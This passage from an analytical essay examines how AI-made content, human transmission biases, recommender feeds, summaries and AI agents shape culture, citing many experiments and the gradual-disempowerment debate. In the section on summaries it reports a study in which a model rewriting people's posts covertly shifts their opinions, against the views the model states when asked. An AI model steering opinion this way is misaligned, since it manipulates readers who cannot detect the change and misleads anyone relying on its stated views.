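Creators also decide what a work should do, such as calm a baby, mock a king or keep people watching advertisements. A language model can suggest good purposes, but it usually works towards an aim that a user or company has given it. So people may go on choosing what works are for even if they no longer make them. But very few people may make those choices, and it matters whether their choices have any effect after machines have done the rest.

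In their second experiment with the writing chains, Li and colleagues put people in one of the four roles and left the others to AI. Human planners raised the diversity of the final stories to 0.358. Human writers, who worked from an AI plan, raised it to 0.278. Their first drafts were about as varied as those based on human plans, but the AI's later revisions removed more of the variation. Human reviewers left diversity at 0.214, which was not statistically different from the all-AI chains. Human revisers raised it most, to 0.401, because no AI edited the text after them. None of the four came close to the diversity of the all-human chains.

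Li and colleagues recommend that humans do the planning, because it added lasting variety and, they say, kept creativity at the level of AI. The lasting variety is well supported, but the claim about creativity is weaker. With about 24 chains for each role, the final stories from human plans did not differ reliably in creativity from either the all-AI stories or the all-human ones. Average creativity scores for the four roles ranged from 4.54 for revising to 5.33 for reviewing, but the differences among them were not statistically significant.

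The best role also depends on what one wants. Li and colleagues combined the two measures, after putting them on a common scale, as

Value = *u* × diversity + (1 − *u*) × creativity

where *u* is the importance of diversity, from 0 to 1. Reviewing came out best when *u* was below about 0.2, planning between 0.2 and 0.5, and revising above 0.5. Writing was never best. People enjoyed writing more than reviewing, but counting enjoyment changed the ranking only modestly. Writing then won only if enjoyment mattered far more than anything else.

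A plan in this experiment specified elements such as the characters and the central conflict. The researchers had already set the stories' purpose by telling every contributor to be as creative as possible. The results therefore suggest that a person who sets the direction early can still influence a work that machines finish. They don't show whether that person will choose an aim that is good for anyone else, and a human plan for a more addictive game might influence the finished product just as much.

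### The power to refuse

The human reviewers had the least influence. They could criticise a story but not change it, and the AI revisers mostly ignored their advice. Yet the reviewers felt they had contributed about as much creatively as people in the other roles, so feeling involved is a poor guide to influence. Even the revisers, who had final say over the text, could not stop a story altogether. The experiment provides little evidence about refusal itself, but it suggests that objections have little effect when whoever does the work can ignore them.

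Creators' power to refuse work comes from being needed, so a creator whom a machine can replace within seconds has very little of it, though a strike might win some back. This power is also an unreliable protection, because many people have written hateful songs for money or out of conviction, and others have refused to write things that deserved an audience.

Language models also refuse some requests, and they may be more dependable in one respect because they don't need to earn a living. But their developers decide what they refuse, and every copy of a model tends to follow the same rules. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* includes a guess that models tell such similar stories because developers have trained them to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content. If so, one company's decision about what to refuse can narrow the stories that millions of people receive. When a single songwriter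 refuses to write a song, others still can. A developer who wants a hateful song can also retrain the model to write it, and the model can't prevent this.

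## How human memory and retelling filter what spreads

A lullaby spreads only if other people remember it and want to sing it. Most of what people hear is never passed on. What does get passed on depends partly on transmission biases, which are regular tendencies in what people remember, copy and retell. "Bias" is a neutral term here. For example, a bias toward repeating warnings about snakes may save lives.

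### What people remember and whom they copy

A content bias favours a variant because of what is in it. People tend to remember and retell threats, bad news and gossip better than neutral material. They also remember mildly counterintuitive things, which break one or two ordinary expectations in a story that otherwise makes sense. A beard that turns into spiders is an example. A context bias favours a variant because of who holds it. People may copy what most of those around them do, or the neighbour who grows the best yams, or someone of high standing who may know nothing about yams. (In religion, people may also look for costly displays of commitment before they adopt a belief.)

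*Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives* (Berl, Samarasinghe and colleagues, 2021) compared several of these biases at once. In the study, 163 people in Britain and the United States listened to two invented creation myths, one in a high-prestige accent and one in a low-prestige accent. After each story, participants played a memory game for about five minutes and then retold the story aloud. They recalled 14% of the details overall, but 34% of those that broke the rules of biology. After adjustment for other factors, a violation of biology multiplied the odds of recall by about 7.6, information about survival by 1.9, and a high-prestige accent by only 1.2. Bad news and social information also improved recall. Moral lessons, happy events and explanations of cause and effect had no reliable advantage.

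An accent is a fairly weak sign of prestige, so the experiment may understate how much people learn from those they admire. It also tested a single retelling rather than a chain of them. All the measured factors, including the biases, explained only about 11% of the variation in recall, and much more depended on the individual listener and the particular detail.

The way people pass stories on also affects which ones spread. In *From Storytelling to Facebook*, Acerbi (2022) had 1,080 people retell short stories in chains of three, and asked another 1,200 whether they would share the same stories on social media. A negative detail helped a story in both settings. A threatening detail helped only in retelling, and a disgusting one helped in neither, although earlier experiments had found that disgust makes stories spread. Acerbi suggests that content biases may be weaker in online sharing because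 nobody has to memorise a story to forward it. This is tentative, since his participants only said what they would share. If he is right, human memory was already losing some of its influence over culture before language models arrived.

### Cultural attractors and iterated learning

The anthropologist Dan Sperber and his followers developed cultural attraction theory, in which an attractor is a stable form towards which versions drift as people retell them. An attractor is only a summary of where people's changes tend to lead. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett had observed such drift in experiments published in 1932, in which British participants gradually changed a Native American story to fit their own culture. Similarly, if singers in ten villages each smoothed out an awkward tune, the ten tunes could end up nearly alike although no village had copied another.

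Iterated learning is a mathematical treatment of a similar process. Each learner observes what the previous learner does, infers the rule behind it, and then follows that rule in front of the next learner. As *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) recounts, Griffiths and Kalish proved in 2007 that under certain conditions such a chain converges on the learners' prior, which is what they expected before they observed anything. The learners must revise their expectations by Bayes' rule:

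P(rule | observation) ∝ P(observation | rule) × P(rule)

The learners must also share the same prior and, as *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) explains, draw their conclusions from the same resulting distribution. For example, a learner who thinks a rule is 60% likely adopts it 60% of the time.

Suppose a village has either a slow custom, under which two in three lullabies are slow, or a lively custom, under which one in three is. Every new parent starts out thinking the slow custom 70% likely, hears one song, and then adopts each custom with the probability they now give it. A slow song raises the probability of the slow custom to about 82%, and a lively song lowers it to about 54%. If the village starts with the lively custom, the first new parent has a 63% chance of adopting the slow one (⅓ × 82% + ⅔ × 54%). The chance is 69% for the next parent and about 70% for everyone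 after that. A village that starts with the slow custom also ends up at about 70%, so within a few generations the original custom makes almost no difference.

If parents always adopt whichever custom seems more likely, the result is more extreme. Even after a lively song, the slow custom still seems slightly more likely, so every parent chooses it and a 70% leaning becomes a universal practice. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* argues more generally that transmission can amplify learners' weak biases into near-universal patterns. A universal custom is therefore poor evidence that people strongly need it.

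Experiments with people give the theorem some support. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* cites one in which chains of people learned how one quantity varied with another. Within four generations, they settled on a straight line sloping upwards, whatever relationship the researchers had shown each chain's first learner.

The theorem leaves out much of ordinary teaching. The parent in the example passes on one song at a time, but a grandmother can explain which songs worked for which of her six children and how sure she is. *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which each learner passes on all their beliefs and how likely they think each one is. The chain then behaves like one learner who has seen everyone's evidence, so knowledge accumulates.

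The theorem also leaves out selection. *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals* treats iterated learning as a way to find where culture settles without anything like selection. In real life people do select, as when parents drop a song that keeps the baby awake. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* cites a similar result for artificial languages. Chains of learners who never had to communicate produced degenerate languages, while chains who did have to communicate produced languages that were both learnable and expressive. Retelling alone seems to draw culture towards what is easy to learn, but people have to use what they learn for it to work as well.

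### A message about triclosan

In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) studied how people pass on a message about risk. They ran 15 chains of about ten people each. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six media articles with differing views of triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent. The first person then discussed triclosan with the second for as long as they liked, the second discussed it with the third, and so on down the chain.

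Most of the content disappeared. In one typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces of information. Thirteen reached the next conversation and three reached the end, all distorted. People along the way added seven new pieces, two of which survived. The chains also became less alike. On average, 53% of the information in one chain's first conversation was missing from another's, and by the tenth conversation this rose to 87%. One chain ended up concentrating on breast-feeding and another on protests by Greenpeace.

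Negative statements outlasted positive ones. On the researchers' fitted curves, the number of negative statements at the tenth position was about 24% of the number at the start, compared with only 11% for positive statements. People who thought triclosan more dangerous also tended to drop the reassuring parts. That correlation was weak (0.25), and people reported their opinions after their conversations, so the conversations may have shaped the opinions. The influence on listeners was clearer, with their view of the risk moving, on average, a little under halfway towards the slant of what they had heard.

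In a computer simulation that Moussaïd and colleagues built from these results, groups with a slight initial leaning usually became more extreme as a message passed along, even if the message was neutral. A neutral message in a neutral group could also end up very alarming or very reassuring because later speakers amplified chance changes. The simulated people could not look anything up or hear from a second source, though real people often can.

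### Whether these filters favour human interests

The usual explanation for the bias towards threats is that some mistakes do more harm than others. Someone who flees from a harmless rustle in the grass loses a few seconds, but someone who ignores a snake may die. So it made sense for people to believe and repeat warnings on little evidence, at least where the danger was nearby and others could check. But many of today's warnings concern chemicals, vaccines or distant strangers, and few of the people who pass them on can check them.

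The memory that helps people retain useful warnings also helps them retain rumours. *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs* points out that the spread of a variant depends on how well it fits the minds of learners as well as on how useful it is. For example, Acerbi describes experiments in which people passed on stories about bloodletting more successfully than stories about another treatment, which may help to explain why such a harmful practice was so popular. Useful knowledge often consists of dull explanations and percentages. If explanations of cause and effect have no advantage in memory, as Berl and colleagues' results suggest, people may remember a frightening story about a baby's cot and forget how to make the cot safe.

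Context biases, such as copying successful people or the majority, can correct some of this. Copying the farmer with the best yams is sensible if the yams are easy to compare and her methods produced them, but not if she simply has better soil. Copying the majority works best when its members have judged for themselves, because a thousand people who copied one person provide no more evidence than that one person. *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics* mentions a tournament between learning strategies in which most of the winners combined copying successful individuals with learning for themselves. It also notes that harmful traits can persist when people learn from others besides their parents, although such traits sometimes become useful when conditions change.

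Human transmission keeps culture tied to what people notice and remember, but only loosely to what is good for them. It serves their interests better when the people who pass something on also use it and can see the results. A mother who sings a lullaby every night finds out whether it works, but someone can forward a story about triclosan and may never learn if it was true.

### What chains of language models keep and lose

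Early experiments suggested that language models had much the same content biases as people. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) gave the January 2023 version of ChatGPT material from five earlier studies of people. They asked it to shorten each text and then to shorten its own summary, for three steps in total, and ran every chain five times.

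When summarising texts, ChatGPT kept more of the information that fitted gender stereotypes than of the information that did not, and more negative events than positive ones. It also favoured gossip and other social information, threats, and biological oddities. For example, its summaries of a report on running shoes retained warnings about injury better than complaints that the fabric might smell. When a story left unclear why a man took an old woman's bag, most summaries described him as a thief.

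ChatGPT differed slightly from people. In the original human study, people at first retained information that contradicted gender stereotypes better than information that fit them, and this reversed only later in the chain. ChatGPT favoured the stereotypes from the first step. It made most of its changes to the texts in that step, so a single summary was enough to produce the biases.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran longer chains of 50 steps with six models. They started from 20 texts and asked the models to rephrase each text, take inspiration from it or continue it. To find attractors, they fitted a straight line between a property of the original text and the same property at the end of the chain:

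final = *I* + *s* × initial

If *s* is between −1 and 1, repeating the process leads to a fixed point at *I* / (1 − *s*). Perez and colleagues call 1 − *s* the strength of the attractor. In an invented example where *I* is 0.4 and *s* is 0.2, texts that start at 0 and 1 end the first chain at 0.4 and 0.6, end a second chain at 0.48 and 0.52, and approach 0.5 as the process repeats. Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every combination of model, task and property, but by their definition even a slight narrowing of the differences between texts counts as one.

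Open-ended tasks produced stronger attractors than rephrasing did. Attractors were especially strong for rude and disrespectful language, which quickly fell almost to zero. Fine-tuning, a form of post-training, also moved some attractors, so the tuned models' texts ended up shorter and harder to read than those from the untuned versions. Results after one step were a poor predictor of results after many. In one comparison, Mistral's model looked less toxic than a Llama model at first, but after nine steps the Llama model was much less toxic.

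All these models are now old. *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) used a newer one, Gemini 3.0 Flash, and ran 100 chains of 100 steps for each text. Each copy of the model received the previous copy's message and was told to share the important parts with the next AI agent. One text was an invented news story about a city's plan to renovate three libraries, with 26 facts and other details. On average, 8.8 of them survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. The city's name always survived, but most quotations and words expressing uncertainty disappeared within a step or two. The story shrank from 195 words to about 50. Telling the model to share the important parts encourages some of this loss, so the kinds of details it dropped are more informative than the amount.

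In another test, ten texts about artificial sweeteners ranged from very tentative to absurdly certain. They all converged on moderate confidence, about 4.4 on a scale from 0 to 10. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), by contrast, repeated paraphrasing by language models made medical statements more and more certain, so moderation is not a general rule. Images can converge too. *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* reports that AI systems which take turns describing and drawing pictures end up with stock scenes. (The writing chains that Li and colleagues ran with people and AI are a different case, because their contributors were revising fiction and not relaying information.)

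Ghafouri and Ferrara also found that strong emotion faded. The most excited version of a post about changing jobs fell from 6.75 to 3.65 on a seven-point scale of intensity. Of the posts that expressed disgust, only 4% still did at the end, and 61% expressed hope instead. Anger and anxiety survived all 100 steps in more than 90% of chains. But when the researchers then asked the model to present the message to a human reader, anxiety survived in only 27% and anger in 59%, and hope replaced most of the rest. An AI judge made these ratings. If they were accurate, asking the model once to write for a person removed anxiety more often than passing the message between models 100 times.

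People then read either the originals or the relayed versions. Readers of the original library story answered 81% of factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for readers of the relayed one, which no longer contained some of the facts. Only 1% of those who read the relayed version could identify the councilman who voted against the plan. They also rated it less informative than the original, so they seem to have noticed that something was missing. Readers found relayed texts more credible, but that result comes from the sweetener texts, so it doesn't show that the same text seemed more trustworthy while telling people less.

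These models lost less of their message over far more steps than the people who discussed triclosan. This is weak evidence that models retell messages better, since the people spoke from memory and the models had the previous text in front of them. The human chains became more alarming and more different from one another, whereas the AI chains became calmer and more similar in tone. The AI chains were likely to converge because they used copies of one model with the same instruction, and different models might converge less. Some AI filtering also resembles human judgement. When four arguments about a policy competed in one text, those that people tend to find persuasive kept 25% of their content, compared with 14% for weaker ones, and the model showed little political preference.

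People might be better off with a calmer filter that passes on fewer frightening rumours and less overclaiming. But the model softened justified anger along with everything else, and people who have been harmed often need others to hear their anger before anything changes.

### Why a human-like bias is not dependence

As Acerbi and Stubbersfield point out, a language model's biases can only come from its training material. People wrote that material, and their own biases influenced what they chose to record and repeat, so a model can favour threats and gossip much as people do. But what a model passes on does not depend on people remembering it, so it can keep repeating a rumour about sprained ankles after everyone who believed the rumour has forgotten it or died.

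The difference appears when people's needs or opinions change. Suppose thousands of people buy the shoes and their ankles are fine. In a human chain, fewer people repeat the warning as they learn from experience. A model trained on the old warnings may keep repeating them until someone retrains it or gives it newer information. Its bias is still human-like, but it reflects what people used to repeat. The effects of fine-tuning suggest that developers can also change a model's biases without changing anybody's mind, whereas removing the fear of threats from a whole population would be much harder.

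Culture can also depend on people when the technology that spreads it doesn't select material the way human memory does. A printing press can copy gossip as easily as any other text, but for a long time every printed song still needed people to sing it.

Developers still train models on human writing and human ratings, and customers complain when the results are bad. These human influences may keep models' biases fairly close to people's for a long time, but they depend on a small number of companies continuing to maintain them.

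A simple equation illustrates what happens when people and AI pass on the same material. Let *p* be the share of people who hold a variant, and let *B* be the net bias in its favour. After one round of transmission the share is

*p*′ = *p* + *Bp*(1 − *p*)

A positive *B* makes the variant spread and a negative *B* makes it decline. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) makes change slow when almost nobody or almost everybody holds the variant. Suppose that human transmission has a bias of +0.10 and AI transmission a bias of −0.05. These numbers are purely illustrative, and no experiment has measured them. If AI does a fraction *a* of the transmission, the net bias is

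*B* = 0.10(1 − *a*) − 0.05*a* = 0.10 − 0.15*a*

This is zero when *a* is two thirds. Below that fraction the variant spreads, and above it the variant declines.

| Share of transmission by AI | Net bias *B* | Share after one round, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.100 | 52.5% |
| Half | +0.025 | 50.6% |
| Two thirds | 0 | 50.0% |
| Four fifths | −0.020 | 49.5% |
| All | −0.050 | 48.8% |

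The decline can be slow enough to miss. When AI does four fifths of the transmission, the variant takes about 110 rounds to fall from 50% to 10%, even though people still favour it as much as ever. Whether its loss is bad depends on the variant, because the same arithmetic applies to a useful warning and a false rumour.

The equation leaves a lot out. It assumes that people and AI draw on one common pool and that their biases stay fixed, and it ignores changes to the variant as it spreads. People who mostly hear AI versions might come to share the AI's bias, and then the variant would decline sooner.

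The equation also shows that a human-like bias in AI guarantees little. Suppose AI does half of the transmission and has a bias of +0.05, in the same direction as the human bias. The net bias is +0.075, and the variant spreads. If a developer then retrains the model so that its bias becomes −0.20, the net bias falls to −0.05 and the variant declines, even though people's bias has not changed.

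## Whether choosing among machine-made options is enough

People might steer machine-made culture by choosing what to keep, much as dog breeders did. Breeders produced sheepdogs and greyhounds long before anyone knew what a gene was, by keeping the puppies they liked from each litter and breeding from those. Even if machines wrote and passed on every lullaby, parents could keep the songs that settled the baby and drop the rest, and suppliers would have to offer more of what parents kept.

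A company that loses its audience whenever it offers rubbish has a reason to offer something better, even if it doesn't care about the audience. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* extends this argument to any culture that AI systems develop among themselves. If people understood that such a culture was harming them, they would take their money to AI systems that were better for them. Kulveit replies that this proves too much, since even the richest people often adopt ideas that are bad for them.

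An abundance of AI-made content may also help the audience. A commenter in the same debate says the court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, despite his hostile opinions, because hardly anyone else was as witty. AI could make witty writing easy to produce. Groups that funded only 1% of AI-made content might then make it about as engaging as the other 99%, and people who preferred its message could choose it. This is a good argument about quality, but it doesn't explain how people would come across the 1%.

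### What Roger and Douglas disagree about

In the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Fabien Roger doubted the paper partly because he expected human consumers to "remain able to choose what culture they consume". He agreed that manipulative AI media were worrying, but guessed that if things became obviously bad, people would be able to tell before it was too late. Raymond Douglas, a co-author, replied that he was confused about where they disagreed and was not sure why being able to choose would help.

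Roger replied that AI could supply better-tailored entertainment and AI friends, but he did not see how this would completely fool everyone about the state of the world. If people were starving while their country built gold statues for AI gods, he asked, what would stop a politician from winning an election by promising to end it? Another participant objected, much as Sahoo does, that people may notice the harm too late.

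Roger is probably right about the gold statues. People can reject a culture that has plainly ruined them, provided that they have something else to turn to. Douglas did not spell out his doubt, but one way to do so is that choosing changes what a person gets without necessarily changing what is on offer, and people can freely choose things that are bad for them. Choice seems to steer culture only under certain conditions:

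- The options differ in ways that matter.
- The chooser can tell what is good from what is merely attractive.
- The chooser can leave, and has somewhere better to go.
- The choices affect what suppliers make next.

Shepherds met all of these fairly well. Puppies vary, a shepherd could soon see whether a dog was any use with sheep, he didn't have to keep it, and he bred only from the good ones. Breeders of show dogs had just as much control, but they selected for looks, and some produced flat-faced breeds that struggle to breathe.

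### Picking the best of a thousand

A simple model shows how much depends on telling the good from the attractive. Suppose that each new lullaby has an appeal *A*, which is how much a parent likes it on first hearing, and a benefit *B*, which is how much good it does the family over the next year. Both are in standard deviations from the average, and they are jointly normal with correlation *r*. The expected benefit of a song with a given appeal is then

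E[*B* | *A*] = *r* × *A*

A parent who picks the most appealing of *n* songs therefore gets an expected benefit of *r* times the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. That expected maximum is 1.54 for 10 songs and 3.24 for 1,000.

| Correlation *r* | Expected benefit, best of 10 | Expected benefit, best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.54 | +3.24 |
| 0.5 | +0.77 | +1.62 |
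| 0.2 | +0.31 | +0.65 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.2 | −0.31 | −0.65 |

Picking at random would give zero. More options help if *r* is positive and do harm if it is negative, because the parent then picks songs that are worse for the family. Better judgment can also make up for having far fewer options. A parent with a correlation of 0.5 who chooses from 10 songs does about as well as one with a correlation of 0.24 who chooses from 1,000.

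The model treats *r* as fixed, which is generous to choice. Suppliers who learn what parents like on first hearing can make songs more appealing without making them any more useful, and *r* then falls as the supply grows. (What parents like may itself come from the songs they have already heard.)

The model also assumes that the songs are independent. If the appeal of any two songs has a correlation of 0.75, the expected appeal of the best one is multiplied by √(1 − 0.75), or one half. The best of 1,000 such songs then scores 1.62, about as much as the best of 12 independent ones. Because language models' stories are so similar, choosing from a thousand machine-made options may be no better than choosing from far fewer independent ones.

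A single choice also conveys very little. Picking one song out of 1,000 settles about as much as answering ten yes-or-no questions, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and any song contains many more decisions than that. *Even if AI makes art, it may be bad for culture* makes a similar complaint that people who use a generator expect it to make most of the choices for them. Breeders overcame this limit by choosing again in every generation. People who repeatedly ask for new versions can do the same, but someone who takes the best of the first batch leaves nearly all the decisions to the machine.

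People may not make much use of variety even when they have it. In Chen and Jiao's *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations* (2026), 50 people looked at grids of eight posters and chose the one they liked most. Some grids ranged from sparse designs to crowded ones, and others held only similar designs. People chose one of the two central posters 56% of the time in the varied grids and 34% of the time in the grids of similar posters, when chance would give 25%. When asked which poster best represented the set, they chose one of those two 66% of the time in the varied grids and 38% in the similar ones.

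Chen and Jiao conclude that people favour central posters more when the options are more varied. They suggest that people automatically form an impression of the average design and favour posters close to it, though they accept that people may just be avoiding extremes. The comparison behind this conclusion is doubtful, because the grids of similar posters had four central positions but the analysis counted only two of the posters there. If people liked all four equally, central posters won about 68% of the choices in those grids, more than in the varied grids.

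The preference for the centre in the varied grids is better supported, although people may simply like posters that are neither bare nor crowded. Despite the paper's title, Chen and Jiao made the posters by hand to control how much they differed. If people choose among AI designs in the same way, developers could offer a wider range and still find people choosing much the same middling designs.

### Feeds

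A recommender feed offers many options, but someone else sets the order in which users see them. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan and Saha (2025) showed 585 people the same posts in different orders on an imitation of Reddit's page of popular posts. Posts lower down got about 40% less engagement, yet participants rarely mentioned rank as a reason for their choices. Rank also did not change how relevant, trustworthy or good they thought the posts were. A platform's engagement counts therefore partly reflect the effects of its own ranking.

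*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) provides better evidence that people engage with things they don't want. Young American adults had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight other posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they would like in an ideal feed. Participants gave significantly more coins to reliable sources but did not engage with them any more than with unreliable ones.

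Thirty-four people showed a gap between coins and behaviour, and the researchers dropped the four who did not. Since one reaction to an unreliable post could be enough to count as a gap, these counts are better evidence of how common small lapses are than of how serious they are.

Twenty of the participants then designed a feed from 15 posts for an imaginary user, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist. Their feeds resembled a ranking by total engagement less than randomly ordered feeds did. They also had more trustworthy sources near the top and about as wide a mix of political views. But people who arrange a feed for someone else may choose what they think is proper, and might not enjoy reading it themselves.

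In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants set up their own feeds by choosing which values they wanted to see more of. The order of posts in these feeds was uncorrelated with the order in their engagement feeds. If the appeal that a platform measures has little or no correlation with what people would choose on reflection, searching through thousands more posts for the most engaging one will do them little good. It could still benefit them, though, because people can misjudge what is good for them even on reflection.

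Users can leave some feeds quite easily. The social network Bluesky lets people switch to feeds that others have built, and *Paper Skygest* (2026) describes one that recommends academic papers. People using that feed still liked and reposted items near the top much more often than those lower down. This may be partly because the best papers were at the top, but Chan and Saha's experiment suggests that position matters too. Switching to another ranking can still be an improvement if the new one is designed for a better purpose.

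Leaving the largest platforms is harder. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires them to offer at least one set of recommendations that doesn't use profiling. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, report that early audits found only limited implementation of such choices. A user can also stop using the app, but may then lose touch with friends who stay on it, and leaving doesn't improve the feed for those friends.

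Choices on a feed affect what people make next, since creators want an audience, but the platform decides which behaviour counts as a choice. Around 2011 and 2012, YouTube stopped aiming mainly for clicks and began to aim for the time people spent watching. Gamba and colleagues give two explanations, and both may be true. Clicks had rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, and longer viewing brought in more advertising money. The switch changed which videos succeeded without any change in what viewers liked.

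### Summaries and rewritten text

An AI summary removes most of the options before the reader can choose. If a summary of ten hotel reviews leaves out the one complaint about mould in the bathroom, the reader can't weigh it. Readers of Ghafouri and Ferrara's relayed library story couldn't weigh the missing facts either.

A summary can also change the slant of what it keeps. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) tested a related task, in which Gemma 3, a Google model, edited people's posts about contested topics to improve them. The model shifted the opinions in the posts towards the "in favour" side on every topic except atheism, where it shifted them against. Asking a model for its views would not reveal the shift, because the models expressed a positive opinion of atheism but tended to rewrite posts against it. Adding a more conservative introduction to the request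 weakened the shift in favour of abortion and could reverse it, so a small change in how a company sets up its tool could alter thousands of posts.

Readers can't easily detect this, since they would need the original to see what had changed. When the original is one click away, a suspicious reader can leave the summary and read that instead. But people ask for summaries to save time, and they would lose that time if they checked every summary against its source. It is more realistic for a few journalists or researchers to do the checking and warn everyone else. That would protect ordinary readers quite well if they heard the warnings and had another summariser to switch to.

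AI rewriting can also weaken the feedback that people give to producers. A hotel and the platform can learn much more from a guest's review than from a click. For *The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems* (2026), Ziv, Unger and Geva trained recommender systems on TripAdvisor reviews and on AI-written versions that matched the same guests' ratings. The systems trained on human reviews were better at predicting guests' ratings and ranking hotels. They also worked well on AI-written reviews, whereas those trained on AI-written reviews did worse on both kinds. The AI-written versions had apparently lost some of what guests thought, even though they matched the ratings.

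The loss was only partial, because AI-written reviews were still better than no text. Giving them a critical, constructive or encouraging tone narrowed the gap further. Ziv and colleagues present this as a strategic opportunity for platforms, but the platform would be choosing the tone, and a guest might reasonably object to that.

### Agents that choose for people

AI agents go further and make the choice. A parent might tell an agent to find a baby monitor, a film or a week's worth of bedtime stories, and see only what it picked. In some ways the agent could choose better than the parent. It can read the fine print on 200 monitors without getting tired, and it can follow what the parent said she wanted instead of what she clicks on late at night. In the lullaby model, a good agent would raise *r*.

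A separate question is whether agents judge as people would. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and plot summaries of 250 films, and had five language models write their own versions. The same models then chose between pairs of items, one with a human-written text and one with a machine-written text, and saw each pair in both orders. People faced the same choices without knowing whether a person or a model had written each text.

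| Item | People who chose GPT-4's version | Models that chose GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% |
| Scientific papers | 61% | 78% |
| Films | 58% | 70% |

With text from the older GPT-3.5, the models' preference was weaker, and for films it was no stronger than people's. The human comparison is the weak part of the study. It relied on 13 research assistants, with only six for each kind of item, and none of them was spending their own money. The models are also old by now. (The result for abstracts is an obvious worry for peer review by machines.)

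Yu and colleagues objected that machine-written text may just communicate well. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answer in *Reply to Yu et al* that they included human judges for this reason, and that "effective" loses its meaning if communication no longer has to work for people. This answer is fair for the product descriptions, where most of the human judges' choices went against GPT-4's text and the models overwhelmingly chose it. For the papers and films, though, people also preferred the machine-written text, and differed from the models only in how strongly they preferred it.

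The models do not seem to favour their own writing in particular. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed 21,828 of the choices to test whether each model chose its own writing more often than the other models chose it. The difference was about 2 percentage points and was not statistically significant. The test would very probably have detected a difference of 5 points but could have missed one of 3. Żatuchin is partly affiliated with a company, Rankfor.AI, but the test is careful and uses public data.

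If each agent favoured its own maker's prose, a customer could escape the bias by switching agents, or could at least use two and compare. Switching achieves little if all agents favour the same style, and sellers then need only that style to appeal to every agent.

It might not take many agents to change what sellers write. Suppose a seller can use either the human description or GPT-4's, and that people and agents choose between them as they did in the experiment. If a share *a* of buyers use agents, GPT-4's version wins

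0.36(1 − *a*) + 0.89*a*

of the choices. This passes one half when *a* is about 26%. So sellers could do better with machine-written descriptions while nearly three quarters of buyers still chose for themselves and mostly preferred the human ones. Real buyers rarely see two descriptions of the same product, and the 36% comes from a handful of people, so the exact threshold means little. But it shows how a minority of automated choosers could change what everyone else is offered.

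Some agents' choices also depend on things unrelated to the item. In Żatuchin's reanalysis, the order of the two texts decided a median of 40% of the items in the runs that recorded it. Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale found that information about a text's source systematically biased how models evaluated it, according to the University of Zurich's *LLM judgement*. Spitale advises using language models as assistants but never as judges. That seems too strict for choosing baby monitors, where a mistake matters little and the parent soon discovers it, but more sensible for news or political advice.

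Automated investment services give some idea of how people behave when software chooses for them. These services ask customers about their goals and attitude to risk, then select a portfolio. Gamba and colleagues cite audits from roughly 2018 to 2020 in which some of the questions had no observable effect on the customer's risk category. Investors who had previously held only shares stayed at one service's default of 50%. They were formally free to change the setting, but the default largely determined the outcome.

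The history of spam filters is more encouraging for individual users than for users as a group. Inboxes are much cleaner than they were in the mid-2000s, and few people would want to sort their own spam again. But Gamba and colleagues argue that over the same period, the rules moved from volunteer blocklists, which anyone could dispute in public, to proprietary software and an industry forum with restricted membership and closed proceedings. If a small organisation's newsletters keep failing to arrive, it now has little idea why, and its readers can't choose to read them.

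To serve its user, an agent also needs access to the platforms where it has to act. In 2019 Google announced new rules for Chrome extensions, citing security and performance. The rules still allowed ad blockers but limited what they could do, so users who want the full version of uBlock Origin, for example, now have to use another browser, such as Firefox. A platform could similarly refuse to let an agent reorder a user's feed, even if the user had clearly asked for it.

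Many decisions about what agents can do now concern the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools and data. Anthropic released it in 2024 and later donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, whose governing board consists of platform providers. Organisations that represent users have no formal standing there. Gamba and colleagues think the standard is still new enough for users and the public to influence it.

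## When taste is formed by what is on offer

A parent choosing among a thousand lullabies relies on a taste formed largely by songs she has already heard. If machines supply most of those songs, they also help form the taste that should keep the machines in check. Economists call such a taste endogenous because it is shaped partly by the goods and institutions people use it to judge.

Economists have mostly discussed this as a problem for consumer sovereignty, a phrase that William Hutt popularised in the 1930s. The phrase can mean that consumers' choices determine what firms produce, or that they should, usually because people are the best judges of their own good or because nobody else has a better right to decide. If firms have taught people to want what is already on sale, production still follows consumers' choices, but those choices are weaker evidence that anybody is better off, and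 the ideal loses much of its appeal.

### Galbraith and Hayek

Galbraith argued in *The Affluent Society* (1958, revised 1998) that production that creates the wants it satisfies "only fills a void that it has itself created". He imagined a man whom demons assail every morning with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware or orange squash. Anyone would applaud an effort to find him the goods, but if he had raised the demons himself and feeding them only stirred them up, he might do better with fewer demons.

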